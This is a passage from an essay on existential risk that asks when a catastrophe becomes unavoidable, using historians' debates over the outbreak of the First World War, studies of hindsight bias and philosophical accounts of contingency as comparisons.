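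This fits awkwardly with Bostrom's 2013 classification. The classification includes an endless cycle because humanity never reaches maturity, but his definition refers to the *destruction* of potential, and in this case there was none to destroy. We could call the situation a tragedy, or a disappointing future of the kind Dickens describes, without looking for a date.

The answer changes if the first civilisation had a 30% chance and used up the essential metal before it collapsed. Its collapse reduces expected value from 30 to 0, so the existential catastrophe happens then, even if people recover within a century and build a hundred more civilisations. A historian of the later civilisations might see no difference between this world and the one that was hopeless from the start. She would need to know what the first civilisation could have done to tell whether the catastrophe has a date.

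When humanity loses its potential also depends on why civilisations keep collapsing. If each one destroys itself in a war that people could have chosen not to fight, humanity is like the pianist who gives up practising. It keeps its potential through every collapse and loses it only when the last people die.

If life within the cycle has even a little value, a disaster that ends the cycle early by killing everyone is an existential catastrophe with a clear date. The same would be true of the eruption in the timeline if life under the regime were worth something. But the loss is small compared with the potential of a civilisation that might have reached the stars.

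People inside a cycle would rarely know whether it had a way out. Suppose that they begin with two equally likely theories. On one, each civilisation has a 30% chance of reaching security and people always recover from a collapse, so success is certain in the end. On the other, security is impossible. After n collapses, the probability of the hopeful theory is

0.7ⁿ / (0.7ⁿ + 1)

The probability people assign to the first theory is 50% at the start, 41% after one collapse, 14% after five and 3% after ten. The expected value calculated from their beliefs falls with that probability. But the collapses do no lasting damage under either theory. Under the first, people are still certain to succeed, and under the second, they never had any potential to lose. The whole decline comes from people learning which theory is more likely, so counterfactual imaging would count none of it as a loss.

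Arepo faced a version of this problem when building the models. If humanity reached its hundredth civilisation without dying out or becoming interstellar, people then would have good reason to think that both outcomes were very unlikely. Arepo was at first unsure whether today's estimates should already allow for this. Arepo later decided that they should not, because the models are meant to compare actions we could take now, which requires our best guess from the evidence we have.

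## Historians on when a war became unavoidable

Nobody has looked back on an existential catastrophe, so writers can test these ways of dating one only on imagined cases. The First World War was a real disaster that raises much the same question. Historians have studied it for more than a century and know almost day by day how it began, but they still disagree about when it became unavoidable.

The First World War killed more than 9 million soldiers and brought down four empires, but it was not an existential catastrophe, because people rebuilt their countries afterwards. These are the main events of the crisis that led to the war.

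| Date in 1914 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 June | Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, kills Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the throne of Austria-Hungary, in Sarajevo |
| 5–6 July | Germany promises to support Austria-Hungary against Serbia |
| 23 July | Austria-Hungary sends Serbia an ultimatum |
| 28 July | Austria-Hungary declares war on Serbia |
| 30 July | Russia, Serbia's protector, orders general mobilisation |
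| 1 August | Germany declares war on Russia |
| 3 August | Germany declares war on France |
| 4 August | Germany invades Belgium, and Britain declares war on Germany |

### MacMillan on the last days of peace

Margaret MacMillan gives one of the latest dates in *The War That Ended Peace* (2013). In a passage that Gizmodo quotes, she writes that Europe could have avoided a general war until 4 August 1914, when Britain decided to fight. In her lecture *Was World War I Inevitable?* (2014), she said that peace was possible "until very late in July 1914".

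The two dates are only days apart, but they seem to refer to different events. By the morning of 4 August, Germany was already at war with Russia and France, so it was too late for peace. Britain could still have stayed out, and the war might then have remained a smaller one on the Continent. Goertz and Levy (2005), in *Causal explanations, necessary conditions, and case studies*, cite Niall Ferguson's controversial argument that Germany would have won such a war and settled for leading a European federation. The Bolshevik Revolution and the Second World War might then never have happened. If Ferguson is right, anyone who regards those disasters as the real catastrophe should prefer the August date, even though the fighting started in July.

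MacMillan bases her case partly on the strength of the forces for peace. Britain and Germany were each other's largest trading partners. Governments had settled about 300 disputes by arbitration since 1794, more than half of them after 1890. Europe had also come through crises over Morocco, Bosnia and the Balkans without a general war. As late as 27 July, a Berlin editor took his family on holiday to Belgium after Germany's foreign secretary assured him that the crisis would be over by the next week.

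The editor's holiday is only weak evidence that war was avoidable. It shows that some well-informed people did not expect one, but the public in Secret Lock-in is hopeful too. The earlier crises are better evidence, because they show that the same governments, with much the same alliances and armies, could step back from war.

A reviewer for the Hoover Institution drew the opposite conclusion from MacMillan's account. The reviewer thought that rational diplomacy should have worked in 1914, and that its failure makes it more credible that the war was inevitable. But when a good goalkeeper misses an easy shot, we don't conclude that the goal was inevitable. Repeated failures would be stronger evidence, but diplomacy had mostly succeeded until then.

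### Clark on a war with no turning point

According to the historian Alexey Uvarov in *Dangers of a self-fulfilling prophecy*, Christopher Clark's book *The Sleepwalkers* does not present the First World War as fated, and Clark finds no single point at which it became inevitable. He traces the war to a chain of decisions, miscalculations and ambitions in several capitals.

Uvarov's own chronology shows that this chain of events had many steps. Austria-Hungary's leaders argued for almost a month before they sent the ultimatum, and the Hungarian prime minister, István Tisza, was particularly opposed to war. Serbia considered accepting the terms, and its prince regent told Tsar Nicholas II that he would agree to whatever the tsar thought necessary. Nicholas offered to freeze Russia's mobilisation if Austria-Hungary promised not to attack. Even after Nicholas ordered mobilisation, Germany asked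 him to withdraw the order before it declared war.

"No single point" could mean that the war became unavoidable gradually. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a general war was 10% after the assassination, 30% after Germany's promise, 60% after the ultimatum on 23 July and 90% after Russia's mobilisation on 30 July. Someone who calls a war unavoidable once it is more likely than not would choose 23 July, while someone who requires 90% would choose 30 July. Clark could accept all these figures and still refuse to choose, because "unavoidable", like "heap", has no exact threshold.

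Clark also explains why so many of the people involved described the war as inevitable. They moved quickly from observing what had happened to believing that it had to happen, and this belief excused them from responsibility. Germany's chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, for example, replied "Oh, if I only knew!" when asked soon after the outbreak how the war had come about. He later regarded it as inevitable, "perhaps in the interest of self-exoneration", as Joseph Nye writes in Project Syndicate (2014).

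### Schroeder on an unavoidable war

Paul Schroeder placed the decisive period before the crisis. Goertz and Levy explain that he asked what could have preserved peace, whereas historians usually ask what caused the war. He concluded that leaders would have found it almost impossible to do everything needed to avoid war, given the rules by which the great powers then conducted foreign policy.

A power that followed those rules looked after its own security and prestige, and expected its rivals to do the same. Keeping the peace in 1914 would have required several powers to break the rules at once. Russia, for instance, would have had to let Austria-Hungary punish Serbia, and Austria-Hungary would have had to trust Russia not to exploit its restraint. Any government that broke the rules alone would have looked weak. According to MacMillan, senior Russians argued in July that their country would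 lose all credibility as a great power if it backed down again.

In *Prudence vs Recklessness* (2025), an extract from a collection of his work, Schroeder writes that historians broadly agree about how the war started and who started it. He thinks the real debate is about "who or what was behind it".

Schroeder's view implies a date before June 1914, but not a specific year. It also makes the war unavoidable only in a fairly weak sense, because the leaders were physically able to cooperate to prevent it but were not going to. One objection is that the same rules were in force in 1912 and 1913, when the great powers kept out of two Balkan wars. To answer it, Schroeder's supporters have to show that something had worsened since then, or that Europe had been lucky.

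### Lebow on the assassination

Richard Ned Lebow thinks that without the assassination there would probably have been no world war. Goertz and Levy call a claim of this form a "necessary condition counterfactual": if X had not occurred, Y would not have occurred. In a weaker version, Y would have been very unlikely.

The assassination could easily have failed. One of Princip's fellow conspirators had already thrown a bomb at Archduke Franz Ferdinand that morning and missed. Princip got his chance when the archduke's driver took a wrong turn and stopped the car close to him. Franz Ferdinand's death gave Austria-Hungary a reason to fight Serbia and removed one of the strongest opponents of such a war, who might have prevented it.

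The obvious reply is that something else would have started the war. Yoav Tenembaum reports in Perspectives on History (2015) that Princip himself, asked in prison how he felt about causing so many deaths, answered that Germany would have found another excuse.

Lebow argues that Germany had little time to find another pretext for war. The balance of power was moving against it, and he argues that within three years it would have been unable to fight Russia and France together. A Europe that reached 1917 in peace might therefore have stayed at peace. Jack Levy draws the opposite conclusion from the same shift, arguing that German leaders could see their opportunity disappearing and so would have created another pretext while they still had time.

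A simple calculation shows what they disagree about. Suppose that, without the assassination, each year had a 20% chance of producing a general war. The chance of one within three years would be

1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

so Europe would have had about an even chance of reaching 1917 in peace. If German leaders were determined to find a pretext, and the yearly chance was 70%, the result is 97%. The figures are invented, but they also show why it matters whether the danger would really have passed in 1917. If the 20% risk had continued for 15 years, the chance of war would have been 96%, and it would be fair to say that a war was almost bound to come, though not this one.

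William Thompson compares Europe to a powder keg. He argues that so many rivalries were active at once that some event like Princip's assassination of Franz Ferdinand was likely to set them off. On this view, events that could do so were common.

Lebow also suggests that the number of underlying causes an outcome has may be unrelated to how probable it was, in a passage from his book *Forbidden Fruit* quoted by Yellin. MacMillan, quoted in Maclean's (2013), calls the First World War "over-determined" because it has so many possible causes, among them the arms race, nationalism, the alliances and imperial rivalry. If Lebow is right, the number of causes may not show that the war was probable.

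He is right if the causes have to occur together. Suppose there are five independent causes, each with a 50% chance of being present at the critical time. If any one of them is enough for war, the chance of war is about 97%. If war requires all five, the chance is about 3%. Historians could list the same five causes in both cases.

The reviewer of Lebow's *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives!* in Times Higher Education objected that an individual's fate, such as the archduke's, always depends on chance, but that Europe's headlong rush into war depended on it far less. This is a fair objection to anyone who thinks that all large events are as fragile as small ones. But it assumes that Europe was already rushing to war before the assassination, which Lebow disputes.

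### Whether a small group could have prevented it

The four historians imply different answers to this question as well as different dates.

| Historian | When the war became unavoidable | Could a small group have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| MacMillan | Late July, or 4 August for a war that included Britain | Yes, the few leaders who had to approve it |
| Clark | At no single point | Yes, leaders in several capitals, on many occasions |
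| Schroeder | Before June 1914 | Almost certainly not |
| Lebow | Not before 28 June | Yes, including the conspirators in Sarajevo |

MacMillan emphasises that only a few people had to decide for or against war. They included the hereditary monarchs of Germany, Austria-Hungary and Russia, and the leading ministers of France and Britain. She thinks the most important decisions were Austria-Hungary's decision to destroy or control Serbia and Germany's decision to support Austria-Hungary. If either government had decided otherwise in early July, there would probably have been no war that summer.

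Britain's foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, came to believe that "no human individual could have prevented it". Like Bethmann Hollweg, he had a personal reason to think so. Levy argues that Germany supported Austria-Hungary only because its leaders believed Britain would stay out, which suggests that a clear warning from Grey in early July might have changed their minds. But Grey could not give one alone, because the British cabinet was divided and would not commit itself until the beginning of August.

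Grey's claim also leaves open the possibility that four or five people in different capitals could have prevented the war together, even if no single person could have. They would have had to trust each other, though most of them were on opposite sides.

MacMillan calls it a tragedy that none of the key leaders had the imagination and courage to resist the pressure for war. A critic could reply with a common argument, described by Goertz and Levy, that larger forces produce the individuals who seem to matter. An empire that prizes military honour tends to promote men who won't back down. If so, replacing one foreign minister would have changed little, because his successor would have been the same sort of man. The argument seems less convincing for the monarchs, who inherited their positions.

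People outside government had some power too. The Second International, which brought together the world's socialist parties, had often discussed a general strike against a European war. MacMillan points out that such a strike could have stopped the trains that carried the armies and closed the mines and factories that supplied them. The French military feared that a fifth of the men it called up would refuse to come, but very few refused.

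The International never firmly committed to a strike. If French workers had stopped the trains while German workers kept theirs running, the French would only have helped Germany to win, so a strike could prevent the war only if workers on both sides trusted each other to join it. Schroeder sees much the same difficulty for governments. A few union leaders could have called a strike, but millions of people would have had to take part, so the group needed to prevent the war was hardly small.

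Other outsiders had influence through personal access. In an interview with Maclean's, *The bestselling historian charts the lead-up to 1914* (2013), MacMillan mentions Rasputin, the Russian royal family's spiritual adviser, who opposed the war but lay ill in Siberia during the crisis after a would-be assassin stabbed him. It is hard to know whether he could have changed the tsar's mind, but it is conceivable, since Nicholas did hesitate over the mobilisation order.

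On Lebow's account, the smallest group that could have prevented the war was the handful of conspirators in Sarajevo, who could have done so by staying at home. But they could not have known that this would save millions of lives. A point of no return depends on what a group knows as well as what it can do, so it would be odd to call 28 June the conspirators' last chance to prevent a world war.

Historians of the invented timeline could have the same argument. A follower of Lebow would point to the engineers of year 60, because without their surveillance technology there would have been no dictatorship. A follower of MacMillan would point to the people who could still have called off the takeover in year 99. A follower of Schroeder would say that if the engineers had refused, others would soon have built the technology. By assumption, no one else would have done so in the timeline, just as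 Lebow assumes that no other event would have replaced the assassination before 1917.

### Contingency and chance

An outcome is *contingent* to the extent that it depended on details that could easily have been different. Writers have also used the word to mean chance, unpredictability or free will, and *Classifying Contingency in the Social Sciences* collects examples of these uses.

In *Historical contingency* (1997), the philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem proposes that an outcome is more contingent, and less necessary, the more sensitive it is to initial conditions. If most small changes at the start would have led to the same result, the result was necessary.

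A marble released on the inside of a bowl comes to rest at the bottom wherever it starts, while a pencil balanced on its point may fall in any direction, depending on a tiny push. Both obey the same laws, and neither behaves randomly. In Ben-Menahem's sense, the marble's final position is nearly necessary and the pencil's is highly contingent.

Two deterministic rules can have opposite effects on a small difference between histories. Suppose two histories begin 0.001 apart on some scale. If the difference doubles every day, after ten days it is 0.001 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 1, about a thousand times as large as at the start. If it halves every day, after ten days it is about 0.000001, and the two histories are almost identical.

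Conversely, a process full of chance can have a nearly inevitable result. Nobody can predict a single spin of a roulette wheel, but a casino that takes millions of bets will almost certainly make a profit over the year.

Ben-Menahem's definition lets a historian call the war contingent without taking a position on determinism or on whether the leaders had free will, and she mentions this as an advantage. If "unavoidable" just meant "determined", determinism would make every event equally unavoidable. Her definition also lets historians speak of tendencies without supposing that history has a goal.

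How sensitive an outcome is to small changes varies over time, which gives a way to date when it became unavoidable. The First World War became unavoidable when small changes could no longer have prevented it. On the morning of 28 June 1914, a different turn by Franz Ferdinand's driver might have been enough. By 3 August, no change that small would have stopped the German army.

Whether a war was unavoidable depends on how we describe the outcome. Ben-Menahem returned to this in *Historical Necessity and Contingency* (2009), which treats necessity as a degree of stability and connects it with description. "Germany invades Belgium on 4 August 1914" is very sensitive to earlier events, since a one-day delay in Vienna might have made it false, while "the great powers of Europe fight each other at some time before 1930" is much less sensitive. Lebow's examples tend to support the contingency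 of the first outcome and Schroeder's arguments the necessity of the second, so they disagree only if they are discussing the same outcome.

Existential catastrophes raise the same issue. One general's mood may have determined the date of the takeover in year 100, but much larger facts about technology and politics may have already settled whether humanity would ever fall under a permanent dictatorship.

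### How experts judge inevitability in hindsight

"Hindsight bias" is psychologists' term for the tendency to think that whatever happened was bound to happen, as Cass Sunstein explains in *Altered Pasts reviewed by Cass R. Sunstein*. It could make historians think a war became unavoidable earlier than it did. In *Poking Counterfactual Holes in Covering Laws* (2001), Lebow and the psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how professional observers of world politics make such judgements.

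Some of these studies examined who rejects "close-call" counterfactuals, which imply that history could easily have gone another way. Experts rejected them most when they strongly believed in a general law of politics and liked complete explanations. For example, someone who believes that nuclear weapons reliably prevent wars between great powers has a reason to think that the Cuban missile crisis was never very dangerous.

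Tetlock and Lebow used the Cuban Missile Crisis for an experiment. In October 1962, the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and the two countries came close to war before the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to remove them. The researchers asked experts to estimate how likely some peaceful ending had been on each day of the crisis, starting from its peaceful end, when the probability was 100%, and working backwards.

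The answers form an "inevitability curve", which rises towards 100% as the end of the crisis approaches. The experts also judged how likely the crisis was, on each day, to end more violently. These answers form an "impossibility curve", which falls towards zero. Since the crisis had to end either peacefully or violently, the two probabilities for any day should add up to 100%.

When the question treated the violent endings as a single category, the experts' probabilities totaled only slightly more than 100%. The researchers then divided that category by whether the violence stayed in the Caribbean or spread, how many people died, and whether anyone used nuclear weapons. The experts judged each possibility separately. These probabilities added up to much more than the single figure for violence, and the totals rose well above 100%.

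For example, an expert might think that on 22 October there was a 70% chance of peace and a 30% chance of violence. Asked about particular kinds of violence, she might give a small naval battle 20%, a larger war in the Caribbean 20%, a conventional war that spreads to Europe 15%, and a nuclear war 10%. None of these looks unreasonable alone, but they add up to 65%. With the 70% for peace, the total is 135%.

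Spelling out the alternatives therefore leads people to judge that those outcomes stayed possible for longer. An expert who asks only when peace became likely may decide that the crisis was nearly over by 24 October. After considering each way it could have gone wrong, the same expert may think it was still dangerous on 27 October.

The later date could still be wrong, because at least one of the imaginary expert's answers has to be wrong and it could be the 65%. Tetlock and Lebow recognise that thinking about alternatives can free experts from the feeling that history had to happen as it did, but that the more effort experts put into it, the more likely they are to give too much probability to too many scenarios. The researchers recommend asking both questions and adjusting the answers until they are consistent.

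The experiment shows that knowledgeable people give inconsistent answers about when an outcome became inevitable, depending on how the question is asked. It does not measure hindsight bias directly, which would require the probabilities that the same experts gave in 1962, before they knew the outcome.

The debate about 1914 may suffer from the same problem. MacMillan describes many moments at which the leaders could have chosen peace, and a reader who considers each of them will tend to think the war was avoidable until very late. Thompson counts the rivalries that pushed Europe towards war, which may make the war look unavoidable much earlier. Readers of either account could be reacting to what the author lists as well as to the evidence.

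### Dupuy on events that could not have failed to occur

The French philosopher Jean-Pierre Dupuy (2023), in *The War That Must Not Occur*, thinks that once a major catastrophe appears possible, we have to assume that it will occur. His subject is nuclear war, and he intends the assumption as a way to prevent it.

The idea depends on two conceptions of time. In the ordinary one, the future depends on our decisions and branches into many possibilities. In the other, every event that occurs had to occur. On Dupuy's view, a catastrophe is not necessary before it happens, but once it happens, it becomes true that it was always going to happen.

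Dupuy developed this idea partly from the philosopher Henri Bergson's memories of August 1914. Until the war broke out, Bergson thought it both probable and impossible. When it came, it immediately seemed quite natural to him. Dupuy concludes that people do not believe in a catastrophe until it is too late, even when they have all the information. If they imagined looking back on it from the future, as something already fixed, they might take it seriously in time.

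This is a very plausible description of how people feel, and it resembles what Clark writes about the leaders of 1914. But it has a strange result when used to date the point at which the war became unavoidable. It implies that on 27 July it was true that Europe might avoid the war, and that by the end of August it was true that Europe could not have avoided it on 27 July. If both statements are correct, there is no date at which the war became unavoidable, because it was avoidable at every point before it began and had been unavoidable only in retrospect.

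The claim may also rest on an ambiguity. "Necessarily, if the war happened, it happened" is trivially true, but it does not imply the much stronger claim that "if the war happened, it happened necessarily." A fair coin that landed heads yesterday had a 50% chance of landing tails before the toss, even though nothing we do now can change the result. Similarly, nobody can now prevent the First World War, but that leaves open whether anyone could have prevented it in July 1914.

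Dupuy could answer that he is proposing a different conception of time, which people can adopt for a practical purpose, rather than describing a logical truth. But then it should apply to good outcomes as well. It would imply that the Cuban missile crisis had to end peacefully and that nuclear war was never a real possibility in 1962, which is the complacent conclusion he most wants to avoid.

MacMillan thinks calling the war inevitable is "dangerous thinking", because people who believe a disaster is certain will not try to prevent it. Dupuy hopes the same belief will make them try harder. The evidence from 1914 favors MacMillan. According to Uvarov, Clark found that by the spring of 1914 many governments had accepted growing confrontation as a fact, which made them readier to fight. German generals who thought war with Russia was coming wanted to fight it before 1917.

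However, those generals believed they could win. Hardly anyone expects to win a nuclear war that destroys civilisation, so believing that one is coming might encourage restraint instead. It might also encourage a government to strike first, if it thought this would reduce the damage to its own side.

Dupuy's method faces a further difficulty if it succeeds. People assume that the catastrophe will occur, act on that assumption, and prevent the catastrophe, which makes the assumption false. They could avoid the contradiction by assuming only that the catastrophe will happen unless they act, but that is an ordinary warning, which again treats the future as dependent on decisions.

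### How far the comparison holds

Historians who disagree about when the war became unavoidable may disagree about the facts. Whether German leaders would have looked for another pretext is partly a factual question. A newly discovered letter or diary could show what they were planning for 1915, and might persuade either Lebow or Levy to change his mind. But Victor Naumann wrote in 1919, in a remark quoted by the Cambridge Blog, that determining from documents who was responsible for the war was by its very nature impossible.

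Historians may instead disagree about which alternatives to allow. Tenembaum thinks it legitimate to ask what would have happened if Princip had missed, but calls it science fiction to suppose that a meteorite had killed him first. Most historians would agree about the meteorite. It is much less clear whether we may imagine a more courageous Kaiser, or a London cabinet that decided a month earlier. If we may, the war was avoidable until late July. If we have to keep the leaders as they were, Schroeder's view looks stronger. A contributor to an H-Diplo/ISSF (2017) forum on counterfactuals notes that different research communities follow different rules about them, and archival evidence cannot settle which rules are correct.

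Historians may also mean different things by "inevitable". Tenembaum distinguishes between saying that the war *would* have happened anyway, which is deterministic, and saying that it *might* have, which leaves room for contingency. Two historians could agree that the chance of war was 80% in early July and still disagree about whether it was unavoidable. More evidence won't resolve that disagreement, because they need to agree on a definition.

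Evidence can settle only the factual disputes about when a war became unavoidable, and the same is true of an existential catastrophe. Someone who studied the timeline could learn how likely an overthrow was in year 100, but she would still have to decide whether a 1% chance is small enough to call the loss unavoidable, and whether to count the possibility that the rulers would have changed their minds.

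The comparison is weaker in one respect, because people can disagree about whether an existential catastrophe has happened at all. The answer depends on what humanity's future was worth and whether the loss will last. Historians agree that the great powers were at war by 4 August 1914 and dispute only how long before then war had become unavoidable.

A war also leaves survivors who can study it. Historians of 1914 have read the archives of both sides, interviewed the people involved and corrected each other for a century. They can also compare the crisis with earlier ones that ended peacefully. Human extinction would leave no one to do this work. History Hit's *Was World War One Inevitable Without Franz Ferdinand's Assassination?* imagines that the United States and the Soviet Union had fought a nuclear war. Future historians, "if there were any", would have explained that two hostile powers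 with huge arsenals were bound to fight. In reality, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged in 1983 that a warning of an American attack was false and did not pass it on.

People can look back on a crisis that might have caused extinction only if it did not. If hindsight bias affects them, it will therefore make the safe ending look more certain than it was. Nobody would survive an extinction to make the opposite mistake of thinking it had been more certain than it was.

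Historians would still exist under a permanent dictatorship, but they might not be honest. In the timeline, scholars in year 400 would depend on archives that the regime controls. Its rulers, like Bethmann Hollweg, would have good reason to present their rise as inevitable, and the decision that closed the last route to freedom in year 150 might not appear in the records.
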